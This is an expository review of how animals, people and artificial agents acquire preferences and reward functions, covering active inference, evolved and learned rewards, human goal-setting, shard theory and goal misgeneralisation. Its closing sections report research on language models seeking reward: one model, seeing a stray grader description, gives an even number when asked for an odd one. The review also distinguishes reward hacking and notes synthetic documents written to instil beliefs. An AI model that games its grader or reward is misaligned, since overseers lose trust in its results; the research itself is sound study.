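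This saves a lot of planning. With eight possible actions and a hundred states, looking 15 steps ahead with one active-inference method would take about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations. In one example from Paul and colleagues, an agent with graded preferences needs to look only four steps ahead instead of eight. But these preferences are closely related to the cached values in temporal-difference learning. The agent has learned how to reach its goal but has not acquired a new one, even though the equations put the goal and the squares around it in the same distribution.

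Torresan and colleagues examined what happens when a designer writes all of an agent's preferences. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. The preferences were either hard, with nearly all the probability on one square, or soft, with the probability spread out according to distance. The researchers also set either a single goal for the whole journey or a separate goal for each step. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

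Agents with a hard goal for each step did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals for each step took longer to learn and sometimes failed later. The performance of agents with only the final goal dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered. In most episodes, at least 60 percent of them succeeded. But these less successful agents learned more about the grid and eventually found all six of the shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might cope better if something blocked one of the routes.

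Preferences can also depend on what the body needs. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) reused their simulated forager with three needs, but made its preferences for food and water depend on its estimates of its own hunger and thirst. For example, if the agent estimates its thirst at 12 and its hunger at 7, it prefers water to food by 5 nats, which makes water 148 times as probable as food under its prior preference. This preference fades as the agent drinks. What the agent wants changes constantly, but it doesn't acquire new wants, because the designer fixed the rule that connects need to preference.

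The forager survived for an average of 56 percent of a 120-step episode with fixed preferences and 67 percent with preferences that followed its needs, but this comparison used only 11 grid layouts, so the difference could have been due to chance. Across 72 further layouts, need-dependent preferences raised survival by about 8 percentage points on average. They did not help on the layouts the researchers had classed as difficult, where an earlier analysis had suggested they would help most.

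In the experiment, preferences also affected what the agent learned about its body. The forager was learning how its sensations corresponded to its levels of hunger, thirst and oxygen. When its preferences followed its needs, it experienced a narrower range of these levels, so it learned slightly more about the levels it visited but less about the full range. An agent that learns its preferences by counting has an additional problem, because the experiences it misses would also have affected what it wants.

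### Frequency and desirability

Counting alone is wrong as a general theory of how animals acquire preferences. The main objection to the counting rule is that things can happen often without being good. Miller's rats came to fear the place where they often received shocks, the dogs and pigs in Rozin's village did not come to prefer the chilli they often ate, and young rats needed more than familiarity with water before they would seek it. Burton and Balleine add that rats readily learn to escape from a cue that signals the absence of expected food, however often they have met the cue.

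A related objection is that such preferences are self-reinforcing. Suppose an agent has three plans, one certain to lead to green, one to red and one to blue, and has nothing left to learn. If it chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G), as in the usual form of the theory, its probability of choosing green equals green's share of the counts. Each time it chooses green, it adds to green's count and so becomes more likely to choose green again.

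Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the proportions eventually settle, but every final mixture is equally likely. Identical agents in identical surroundings would therefore end up with different tastes because of early luck. An agent that always took the best plan would never switch from the first colour it saw.

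Curiosity gives an agent some protection against getting stuck with an arbitrary preference, since an agent with more to learn will try other things. But this protection lasts only while the agent is uncertain, and on the small frozen lake the agent had stopped exploring after five trials. Forgetting also helps. When Sajid and colleagues removed accumulated counts from Pepper agents, the agents kept exploring and didn't keep any preference for long.

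Sajid, Ball and their colleagues defend learning preferences from frequency by arguing that an outcome an agent can achieve repeatedly is evidently compatible with its survival. This is sensible for a healthy animal in its normal surroundings, whose usual body temperature is worth maintaining, but not for an animal that has been starving for weeks. Sajid and colleagues also criticise reinforcement learning as circular, because it defines rewards as whatever reinforces the behaviour that obtains them. Learning from frequency is also circular, because the agent prefers what it usually does and does what it prefers.

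A better reply is that learned preferences do not have to work alone. Kim and colleagues divide an agent's observations into those that matter for survival, o_E, and those that can vary safely, o_I. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, their expected free energy is

G ≈ −E[ln P(o_E)] − E[ln P(o_I)] − (expected information gain).

Only the preference for o_I comes from experience. The preference for o_E is fixed, like the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, so an agent could get used to wearing a bracelet without getting used to starvation.

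How well this works depends on the strength of the fixed preference. When Sajid and colleagues set preferences by hand, they gave the Frisbee an 8-nat advantage over the hole. Suppose the agent also had a learned preference for the hole's surroundings and had never observed the Frisbee's. It would need 2,980 observations of the hole before the learned preference outweighed the fixed one. If the fixed preference were only 2 nats, seven observations would be enough.

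The reply therefore answers the objection that counting would make an animal seek its own death, as long as the fixed preferences are strong. It does so by giving up the idea that history alone can determine what an agent should want. In the simpler of Kim and colleagues' models, all observations belong to o_I, so that version does not test whether the two kinds of preference work well together. The division is also hard to make for real animals, because a rat needs food to survive but has to learn which things are food.

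Counting is most plausible for harmless habits and comforts, such as a usual seat or route home. Even then, it would need to explain why people sometimes tire of familiar things.

### One formula and several systems

Burton and Balleine doubt that one principle can cover all behaviour, partly because responses that look nearly identical can have different causes. An animal may approach food because of an unlearned reaction, a Pavlovian response, a goal or a habit.

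One example concerns how specific a want is. Ganesan and Pearce taught rats that a cue signalled water, then added a second cue and gave them food instead. The first cue still blocked learning about the second, as if the rats had already predicted the food. At some level, then, the brain seems to register only that something good is coming. In other experiments, whether the animal is hungry or thirsty affects how much two cues compete, so the brain must also distinguish food from water. A single list of outcomes and their probabilities does not capture both facts.

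Balleine's rats are harder to explain. After sugar water had made them sick, they avoided only the second of the two actions that led to it. An agent that planned with one prior preference would know that both actions led to the same sugar, and would do less of both.

Defenders of active inference can extend the model with habits, several levels of preference, or cues that influence action directly, and each addition can still minimise free energy. But because the theory can accommodate any number of such systems, it does not predict which ones an animal has. Grimbly and colleagues found a similar problem within the theory. Their simulated forager survived longer if it sensed its most urgent need more precisely, and also, on average, if it gave more weight to what that need required. They conclude that researchers cannot tell from survival alone which of these an animal is doing. Researchers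 would also have to measure how uncertain the animal is about its needs and how close it lets them come to dangerous levels.

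## Reward functions and goals that are themselves learned

The theories so far all assume some built-in standard for judging outcomes. Keramati and Gutkin rely on fixed set points, Burton and Balleine on the body's unlearned response to things like sweetness, and Kim and colleagues on a fixed preference for whatever matters to survival. Other researchers, who work mostly with simulated agents, ask where such standards come from. They treat the reward function as the product of a slower learning process that tries out different reward functions and keeps those from which agents learn well.

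In animals, the slower process is evolution, so the rewards it produces are innate. People may also be able to create new rewards for themselves. Someone who decides to beat a friend at darts, for example, seems to do this on the spot.

### Choosing a reward function by its results

The computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis set out the main version of this idea, the optimal reward framework. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes fitness from reward, which people often confuse. Fitness, F, scores an agent's whole life, for example by how many offspring it leaves. Reward, r, is the number the agent receives from moment to moment and learns from.

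Suppose that an agent with reward function r learns from scratch in some environment, and let h be the history of everything that happens to it. The best reward function is then

r* = arg max over r of the average F(h),

where the average covers many lifetimes in many environments. An outer search tries out reward functions, and inside it each agent searches for good behaviour by ordinary reinforcement learning.

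The candidates in the search include a reward function that rewards fitness directly, giving 1 for the birth of each child and 0 for everything else. The best candidate must therefore do at least as well on average as this function. It may do much better, because an animal rewarded only for births would get no guidance until its first offspring arrived, and it would probably starve before then.

### How opening a box became rewarding

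The following year, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested the framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in place during an agent's life but could be in different corners in the next life. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, while the box was half-open, because the food escaped once the box was fully open. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

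The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food until halfway through. These were the best reward functions they found:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
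|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A half-open box is rewarding in both columns, even though its value in the second is −0.01. Adding the same amount to every situation does not change which behaviour is best, so we can add 0.05 to each value in that column. Ordinary hunger is then worth 0, opening a box 0.04, and eating 0.35 or 0.55.

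Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives, when there was no food, opening boxes. By the time food appeared, they already knew how to reach the boxes and open them. They also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which worked well because a box took ten steps on average to close and the walk was usually shorter. Agents that were rewarded only for eating tended to wait near one box for it to close. Some other reward functions rewarded play too much, and agents with those functions kept both boxes open even longer but did not take the time to eat.

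For the agent, opening a box is an end in itself, because the reward function rewards it directly and the agent need not expect any food. It is a means only to the fitness that the outer search measures. Singh and colleagues point out that eating and sex are also rewarding in themselves, but survived natural selection because they tend to lead to descendants. They conclude that "extrinsic" rewards such as food and "intrinsic" ones such as play differ in degree, depending on how directly each contributes to fitness.

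The experiment shows that a reward for play can arise this way, but the researchers helped considerably by letting the reward function depend on the state of the boxes and choosing a closing probability that made running between boxes advantageous. Evidence that animals have such rewards has to come from animal studies. Singh and colleagues cite findings that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to explore. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas a conditioned reinforcer loses its effect. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea, which Hull's theory requires, that curiosity gets its motivating force from hunger or other bodily needs.

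### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced a larger difference. A simulated bird lived in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see a worm only from the same square, and it planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant about the world. It therefore expected food in places where it had eaten before.

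The reward function had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The second part was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. An action it had taken one step earlier earned 0, and one it had last taken ten steps earlier earned 0.9.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
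|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate the fewest, because it got stuck where it wrongly expected to find them. The best reward function gave much more weight to novelty than to eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically. Some reward for eating was still necessary, because without it the bird would have had little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

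Standard reward shaping could not have produced this result, because it speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and its influence disappears as the agent learns. The bird needed a lasting reward for novelty because its faulty model would have led it to act poorly however long it lived.

The value of such rewards therefore depends on what the agent cannot do. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels argued similarly that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, and that evolution gave people a taste for food and sex because nobody has that understanding. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis drew the practical conclusion that choosing an agent's internal rewards is a separate design problem from setting the designer's own goals.

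If this is right, a better learner needs fewer rewards for things that are only means to an end. An agent in the boxes world with a long enough life and unchanging surroundings would eventually learn the best behaviour from rewards for food alone. Rigoli similarly suggests that animals treat useful things as ends because planning is demanding. But in Rigoli's account the animal acquires those ends through conditioning during its life, while in Singh's framework it is born with them.

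### Evolved evaluators

An older simulation used evolution to search for reward functions. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave each simulated animal two small neural networks. An evaluation network, set by the animal's genes and fixed for life, rated the animal's current situation. An action network chose what to do and could learn. If the rating rose after an action, the animal became more likely to repeat that action in similar situations, and if the rating fell, less likely.

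If the evaluation network rates open ground 0.3 and a square next to a plant 0.8, a step towards the plant produces a reinforcement of 0.5, and the animal learns to approach plants. If the network instead gave 0.8 to a square next to a carnivore, the animal would learn to approach carnivores and would be better off not learning at all. Nobody told the animals which ratings were correct, but those with bad ones tended to die before they could reproduce. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than those that could do only one.

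Batali and Grundy (1996) argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal's system for evaluating its actions has to evolve along with those actions. This seems right, because a reward for cracking nuts is useless to an animal that cannot yet crack them.

Survival times in Ackley and Littman's world are an imperfect guide to how good the evaluators are, because how an agent represents its behaviour can evidently matter as much as how it evaluates the results. In *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world from scratch, released the code and ran 4,000 trials. They compared agents that used the original kind of neural network with agents that chose their actions from an adjustable list of rules. The agents with rule lists survived longer, and some that relied on learning alone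 outlasted neural agents that had both learning and evaluation.

### Learning a reward function by gradient

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one is practical only when the functions are very simple. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) found a more efficient way in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* Their reward function was a neural network, and they worked out how to adjust it from its effect on the agent's learning. Let θ stand for the settings of the agent's policy, which chooses its actions, and η for the settings of the reward network. The method has two loops:

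1. Start a new lifetime with a new task and an agent that acts at random.
2. Let the agent act. Change θ in the direction that increases the reward from the network. Do this several times.
3. Estimate how much task reward the agent will collect over its whole life, using a second network to predict the part still to come.
4. Calculate how a small change in η would have altered the updates to θ, and through them the lifetime's task reward. Change η in the direction that increases it.
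5. Return to step 2 until the lifetime ends, then to step 1 with a new agent. Keep η and discard θ.

Step 2 is the inner loop, in which the agent never learns directly from the task reward. As an example of how the outer loop works, suppose the agent needs a key for its task. Raising the learned reward for the key by 0.1 would make the agent 2 percentage points more likely to fetch it, and fetching it would add 0.5 to the task reward on average. The change would therefore add 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the expected task reward, so the outer loop raises the reward for the key.

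Zheng and colleagues trained reward networks in four small grid worlds and then used each one to teach new agents.

| World | What the task rewarded | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Reaching an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC | Object A (worth −1 to 1), B (−0.5 to 0) or C (0 to 0.5), with values fixed for each lifetime | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then returning to the better of A and C |
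| Key-Box | The same values, but in boxes that opened only with a key worth 0 | Fetching the key, then exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C, which swapped values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the better object shortly before each swap |

In Key-Box, agents that learned from the task reward alone never opened a box. New agents trained with the learned reward did, although the key had no value in itself. In Empty Rooms, the learned reward acted like curiosity that ended once the agent found the goal. Standard exploration bonuses also made agents search, but those agents kept searching after they had found the goal.

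The learned reward depended on the agent's whole history, which proved essential. In one lifetime of Random ABC, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The network encouraged the agent to try A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. The agent's tastes changed in one sense, since the same object brought a different reward from one episode to the next. But a finished reward network can produce these shifts without any change in its own settings, so the agent may be following a fixed rule it inherited. The same ambiguity arose with cocaine and the moving set point.

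Zheng and colleagues also compared rewards with policies as ways to pass on knowledge. When they reversed the agents' controls, so that left became right and up became down, the learned reward still taught new agents well, but inherited policies did badly. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. It depended on where an agent ended up, not how it got there. When nothing had changed, however, one of the two methods that passed on a policy did better, because its agents already knew how to behave.

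This is a good reason for evolution to specify rewards instead of movements, at least in animals whose bodies or surroundings vary. It also suggests how inherited rewards can go wrong. If boxes began opening without a key, agents with the Key-Box reward would probably keep fetching keys for a while, perhaps for life, because the network had never encountered that situation.

### Goals that people set themselves

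Evolution needs many generations to change a reward function and conditioning needs repeated pairings, but people seem able to change theirs by deciding to. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) objected that theories of learning often take goals as given, even though a person's goal affects what she notices, which actions she considers and which outcomes she finds rewarding.

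McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) tested the last of these claims in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*. Participants learned from abstract, computer-generated patterns instead of money or points. Each pattern served as a goal and appeared only once, so it could not gain value through repeated pairing. People could still learn which actions were correct, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, may have helped shape those signals.

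But people learn less well from such goals than from points. *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* raised the possibility that people sometimes fail to encode the goal or recognise it when it appears. Molinaro and Collins (2026) examined the problem more closely in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled the goal and the other the nongoal, and a correct press produced the goal image. Participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each good outcome, which showed whether they had recognised it.

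The first experiment had 54 participants, and each block contained one to four pairs of images. Only one pair mattered on any trial, but people learned less well when the block contained more pairs. Even with one pair, they learned less well than they did with points. They collected goal images about as well as they collected points, so failure to recognise the goal does not explain the difference. Molinaro and Collins think keeping a goal in mind uses some of the working memory that people need for learning.

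Their second experiment, with 51 participants, used simple shapes and kept the number of goal images the same. In some blocks one feature identified all the goals, such as when every goal was a filled shape. In others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Their learning accuracy was somewhere between 3 and 13 percentage points higher with the simple rule. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a short rule, store it in long-term memory and then apply it with little effort. Without a simple rule, people were also worse at recognising goals, which could have explained the result, but the difference in learning remained after the researchers accounted for recognition errors.

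These experiments show that an arbitrary image can serve as the reward term R in the Rescorla-Wagner formula, but it is less clear that participants came to want the image. They presumably already wanted to do well and learned from the label what that meant in the task. If success always has a reward of 1, the experimenter changed only their beliefs about what counts as success.

An experimenter could test whether goal images become rewarding in themselves by using the same ones for several days, then ending the task and letting people choose which images to look at. If people preferred the former goals to equally familiar images that had never been goals, the goal images would have gained some value of their own. If they had no preference, the reward probably came only from succeeding at the task.

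Goals in everyday life may last longer than those in the laboratory. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people become attached to goals they have chosen, often so strongly that they seem irrational. They suggest that this attachment helps people use their mental resources efficiently, protects goals from distractions, and keeps people going when there is no immediate or tangible reward. A goal that persists after the reasons for choosing it have gone is close to what Allport meant by functional autonomy, and it requires no conditioning. But people may also persist because they dislike giving up, and that dislike could be innate.

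### What a goal consists of

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield propose that people and other animals track their current state and the state they want, and try to reduce the distance between the two on several dimensions at once. This extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory from bodily quantities such as glucose to almost anything a person can set a target for.

Suppose a person decides to read 20 books this year. If reward is the reduction in plain distance to that goal, each book is worth 1 and the twenty-first is worth −1. With squared distance, the first book is worth 400 − 361 = 39 and the twentieth is worth only 1. Neither measure seems right, since many people try harder as they get close to a target, and few would regret reading one book too many. The theory needs a different curve for such goals, and perhaps a rule that overshooting is not penalized.

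The proposal explains how a target of reading 20 books can produce reward but not why someone chose that target, and the same is true of a savings target. If someone chose it to become well read or to impress people, the target is still a means to that end.

There is some evidence that the brain values things by their usefulness for a current goal. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) report in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* that parts of the prefrontal cortex represented identical items differently depending on how useful they had been for the goal. They also found a pattern of activity that tracked value regardless of the goal. A new goal can therefore change the value of many things at once, as when getting lost makes a compass worth more than gold, without changing the scale on which the brain measures value.

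Many goals are too complicated to describe as a distance. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They suggest that a goal is like a short computer program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. A program for a throwing game might give one point for every throw that started on the rug and ended in the bin. Replacing "bin" with "desk" creates a new goal, with no need to pair anything with food or approval.

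To collect goals, Davidson and colleagues showed people a virtual model of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. The researchers then translated the 98 games into programs by hand. Five common structures made up almost half of everything in the programs, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People therefore reused a few basic ideas and added unusual touches. They also used common sense, since several games involved stacking blocks but none involved stacking balls.

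The researchers then built a model to invent games. It learned to tell the human games from versions that a computer had randomly damaged, and used what it learned to score new programs. It then repeatedly altered existing programs and kept the highest-scoring ones of each type. A hundred people rated a sample of the games. Those of the same types as the human games scored about as well as real ones on all seven measures, including how fun and how human-like they seemed. Games of new types were harder to understand and seemed less fun. Some combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks.

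The model is a convincing account of which goals people can think of, but thinking of a goal is different from wanting to achieve it. The participants invented games because the researchers asked them to, and the program would return the same score for someone who found the game tedious. Something else must determine which programs a person adopts. Curiosity and a wish for competence are plausible candidates, and both may be innate.

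What a reward function corresponds to in people, if anything, remains unsettled. De Font-Reaulx raised this question in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk in May 2026. One requirement he discusses is that reward should provide a signal for learning. The goal images meet that requirement, but that does not settle whether they are also what people ultimately care about.

### Learning someone else's reward function

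A waiter who learns that a regular customer likes coffee has learned part of the customer's reward function, but he may still hate coffee himself. Inferring what someone wants only adds a belief about the world, which the waiter can use for his own ends, such as getting a tip.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A customer who always chooses coffee over tea might value them at 10 and 4, or at 2 and 1. A function that assigns 0 to everything also fits, because it makes every choice equally good. The program also needs assumptions about what the person knows. Someone who takes the long way home may enjoy the walk or may not know the shortcut.

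Developers of language models use a related method. They ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one, then train a reward model to predict the choices. The model gives each answer a score, r, and a common formula for the prediction is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The scores are estimates of what people prefer. Developers then use this inferred reward function to train a language model. If the people who compared answers were too easily impressed by long ones, the language model will learn to write at length. It may not adopt the raters' preferences as its own goals, since training can give a network a different goal from the one its reward was meant to instil.

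An agent that has inferred another's reward function acquires it when it starts using that function as its own. The clearest test is whether the agent keeps pursuing the goal after the other person stops wanting it. A waiter who has only inferred that a customer wants coffee will stop bringing it if the customer gives it up. A woman who learned as a girl that her father loved opera might still go after he has lost interest. She may have adopted his goal, or she may have discovered that she enjoys the music, in which case her father only introduced her to something she would have liked anyway. Ruling out the second explanation requires an outcome with no appeal of its own, as Greer and Singer-Dudek's plastic discs were meant to be.

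Rigoli suggests that people evolved to adopt one another's goals because this lets them learn more from each other and makes cooperation easier. But mistakes are harder to correct when someone adopts a goal than when they merely infer it. If a waiter misreads what his customer wants, a complaint will correct him, because he was trying to bring what the customer wanted. Someone who has adopted a mistaken version of another person's goal has no such reason to change it, because the goal is now her own.

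## Goals that form inside networks trained by reinforcement learning

A developer who chooses a reward function does not thereby choose what the trained network will pursue. A rat tastes its sugar, but most networks never receive their reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In its basic form the rule is

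change in θ = α × A × ∇ ln π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The term ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, is the reward minus the usual reward in that situation, and α is the learning rate. If the usual reward is 4, an action that earns a reward of 10 has an advantage of 6 and becomes more likely in that situation, while an action that earns 1 has an advantage of −3 and becomes less likely.

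The reward depends on what the network did, regardless of why, so two networks that act alike in every training situation earn the same reward, even if they would act quite differently elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) briefly recounts the best-known example, which comes from a simple video game. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often without the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation does not fail for lack of skill but competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil.

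The original training could not have corrected the mistake, because running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. If the coin had been elsewhere in one level out of fifty, an agent that ignored it would have lost up to 2 percent of its reward, which would have given the algorithm a signal for correcting the mistake.

### Shard theory

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed an account of the values that form through reinforcement learning. They assume that most of the human cortex starts out nearly blank and learns both by predicting its inputs and by reinforcement from simple reward circuits that genes supply. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

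Their main example is a baby with some juice. The baby happens to grab the juice and drink it, and the sugar activates a reward circuit. The reward strengthens whatever computations produced the grab, which at first may amount to "if there is juice in front of me, reach for it". At this stage the baby does nothing about juice it can't see. As it learns more about its surroundings, it can predict that turning around will bring the juice into view, and reward then strengthens the computations that produced the turn. Eventually the baby makes plans to get juice.

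Turner and Pope call such a group of computations a shard. A shard becomes active in situations like the ones where reward strengthened it, so its values depend on context. Someone may rush to help a crying child in front of her but think little about a child in another country, because the rewards that formed her concern came from helping people she could see. An adult has many shards, and her decisions depend on which ones are active and how strongly each favours a given plan.

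The baby in this account wants juice, not reward. It has no concept of its own reward circuit, and the computations that reward strengthened were about juice. Turner makes the same point about machines using the example of a robot that picks up rubbish, which Betley (2026) repeats in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*. The robot might contain a computation that makes it grab whenever its rubbish detector activates near the centre of its view. Training with reward could produce that computation without the robot representing reward.

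In shard theory, a new shard is much like one of Hull's habits, a link between a stimulus and a response. A mature shard is more like an acquired end in Rigoli's sense, but it may be inactive in most places, whereas Rigoli's reward function assigns the same reward to juice wherever the person is.

*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) raises a neuroscientific objection to shard theory as a theory of the brain. It accepts that conditioning depends heavily on context, but argues that Turner and Pope neglect top-down influences. What a person expects, attends to and reasons about affects what she learns from a reward, and can lead her to apply a value far beyond the setting where she learned it. For example, a woman who reads that juice is ruining her teeth may drink less of it at home, at work and on holiday, even if she has never had a bad experience with it.

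The animal evidence somewhat supports this objection. The rats had never had a good experience with the disgustingly salty water, yet they approached a cue for it as soon as they lacked salt, so reward history cannot explain their approach. Turner and Pope could add other brain systems to their theory to account for this, but then reward history alone would no longer determine values. Critics also doubt that the genome specifies as little as the theory assumes.

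None of this seriously weakens shard theory as a description of artificial networks, because an engineer can start a network from random parameters and change it only through reward. The theory fits language models less neatly, since they have already learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

### Predicting a goal from a training history

Shard theory describes how values form but makes few numerical predictions. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from a description of its training.

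Their agents navigated small mazes, which they saw as images, with a new maze in each episode. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. All 108 agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for another 3 million. Brown and Young later added 190 agents that had trained with distractors, objects that brought no reward.

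Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs for 100 episodes each, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had met as a goal. Training had not rewarded a consistent ranking of these objects, but when they gave each object a single score based on an agent's choices in some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

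Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature even more and learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model explains these patterns with a few hidden quantities. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. In this example, the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

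| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training on a black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. Training adds the remaining 2 units, split equally between the two features, so black ends up worth 1. Red stays at 2 because the agent no longer meets red objects. Under the model's formula, an agent choosing between a red ring and a black ring would pick red with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1))), or 73 percent, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching something black.

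This resembles the blocking that Leon Kamin found in rats, because the cross already has value and so leaves less to learn about black. Brown and Young took inspiration from the Rescorla–Wagner formula. The persistence of red also has a parallel in extinction, where a light loses its value only if the animal keeps seeing it without sugar. In the model, red would lose value if a red distractor appeared during the second stage.

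The full model also has a saliency matrix, a table of numbers that describes how readily the agent learns about each feature and how easily it confuses one with another. If shape had twice the saliency of colour, shape would receive four-fifths of the value from a first goal. Brown and Young fitted 57 such settings to all 298 agents, each with about 4.8 million parameters.

The model predicted behaviour better than the alternatives tested, including one that considered only the last stage of training. After being fitted to agents with a single goal, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. Either order matters less overall than the table might suggest, or the model doesn't capture its effects properly.

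The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent was trained only once. The preference for shape probably comes from the type of network. Adding up the values of features suits objects with a colour and a shape, but may not suit a goal such as keeping a promise.

### The expectation that models will seek reward

Maze agents and the baby with its juice don't know what a reward function is, but language models have been trained on text about reinforcement learning, and some can work out how a task is likely to be scored. Several researchers therefore expect training to produce reward-seeking, in which a model does what it expects will earn reward or a high score from the grader, regardless of what users or developers want. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program that runs tests or another model that judges an answer.

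Reinforcement learning might train a model to seek reward for two reasons. If a grader makes mistakes, a model that predicts what the grader will score highly will sometimes outscore one that does what its developers intended. Seeking reward also helps on almost any task, unlike a trick for passing one kind of coding test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several versions of this idea. For example, a model might aim for the reward on the whole training episode, or only for the later reward that the algorithm will credit to its present action.

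Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions that the designers did not intend, though people often confuse the two. Meinke (2026) separates them with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but cannot be seeking it, because it has no concept of reward. A language model that considers cheating on a coding test, decides that a grader would notice, and writes the code properly is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour would look perfect.

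The written reasoning of some recent models gives direct evidence that they think about graders. Højmark and colleagues asked one model, late in its training, for a random odd number. The request came with an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But counting remarks about graders is a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because models do not always write down the considerations they act on, and their final action does not always follow from what they wrote.

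### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measured it by changing the model's beliefs. They wrote large numbers of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers as though an invented fact were true, then trained the model further on them. They preferred this to stating the fact in the model's instructions, because models can be suspicious of what they read there.

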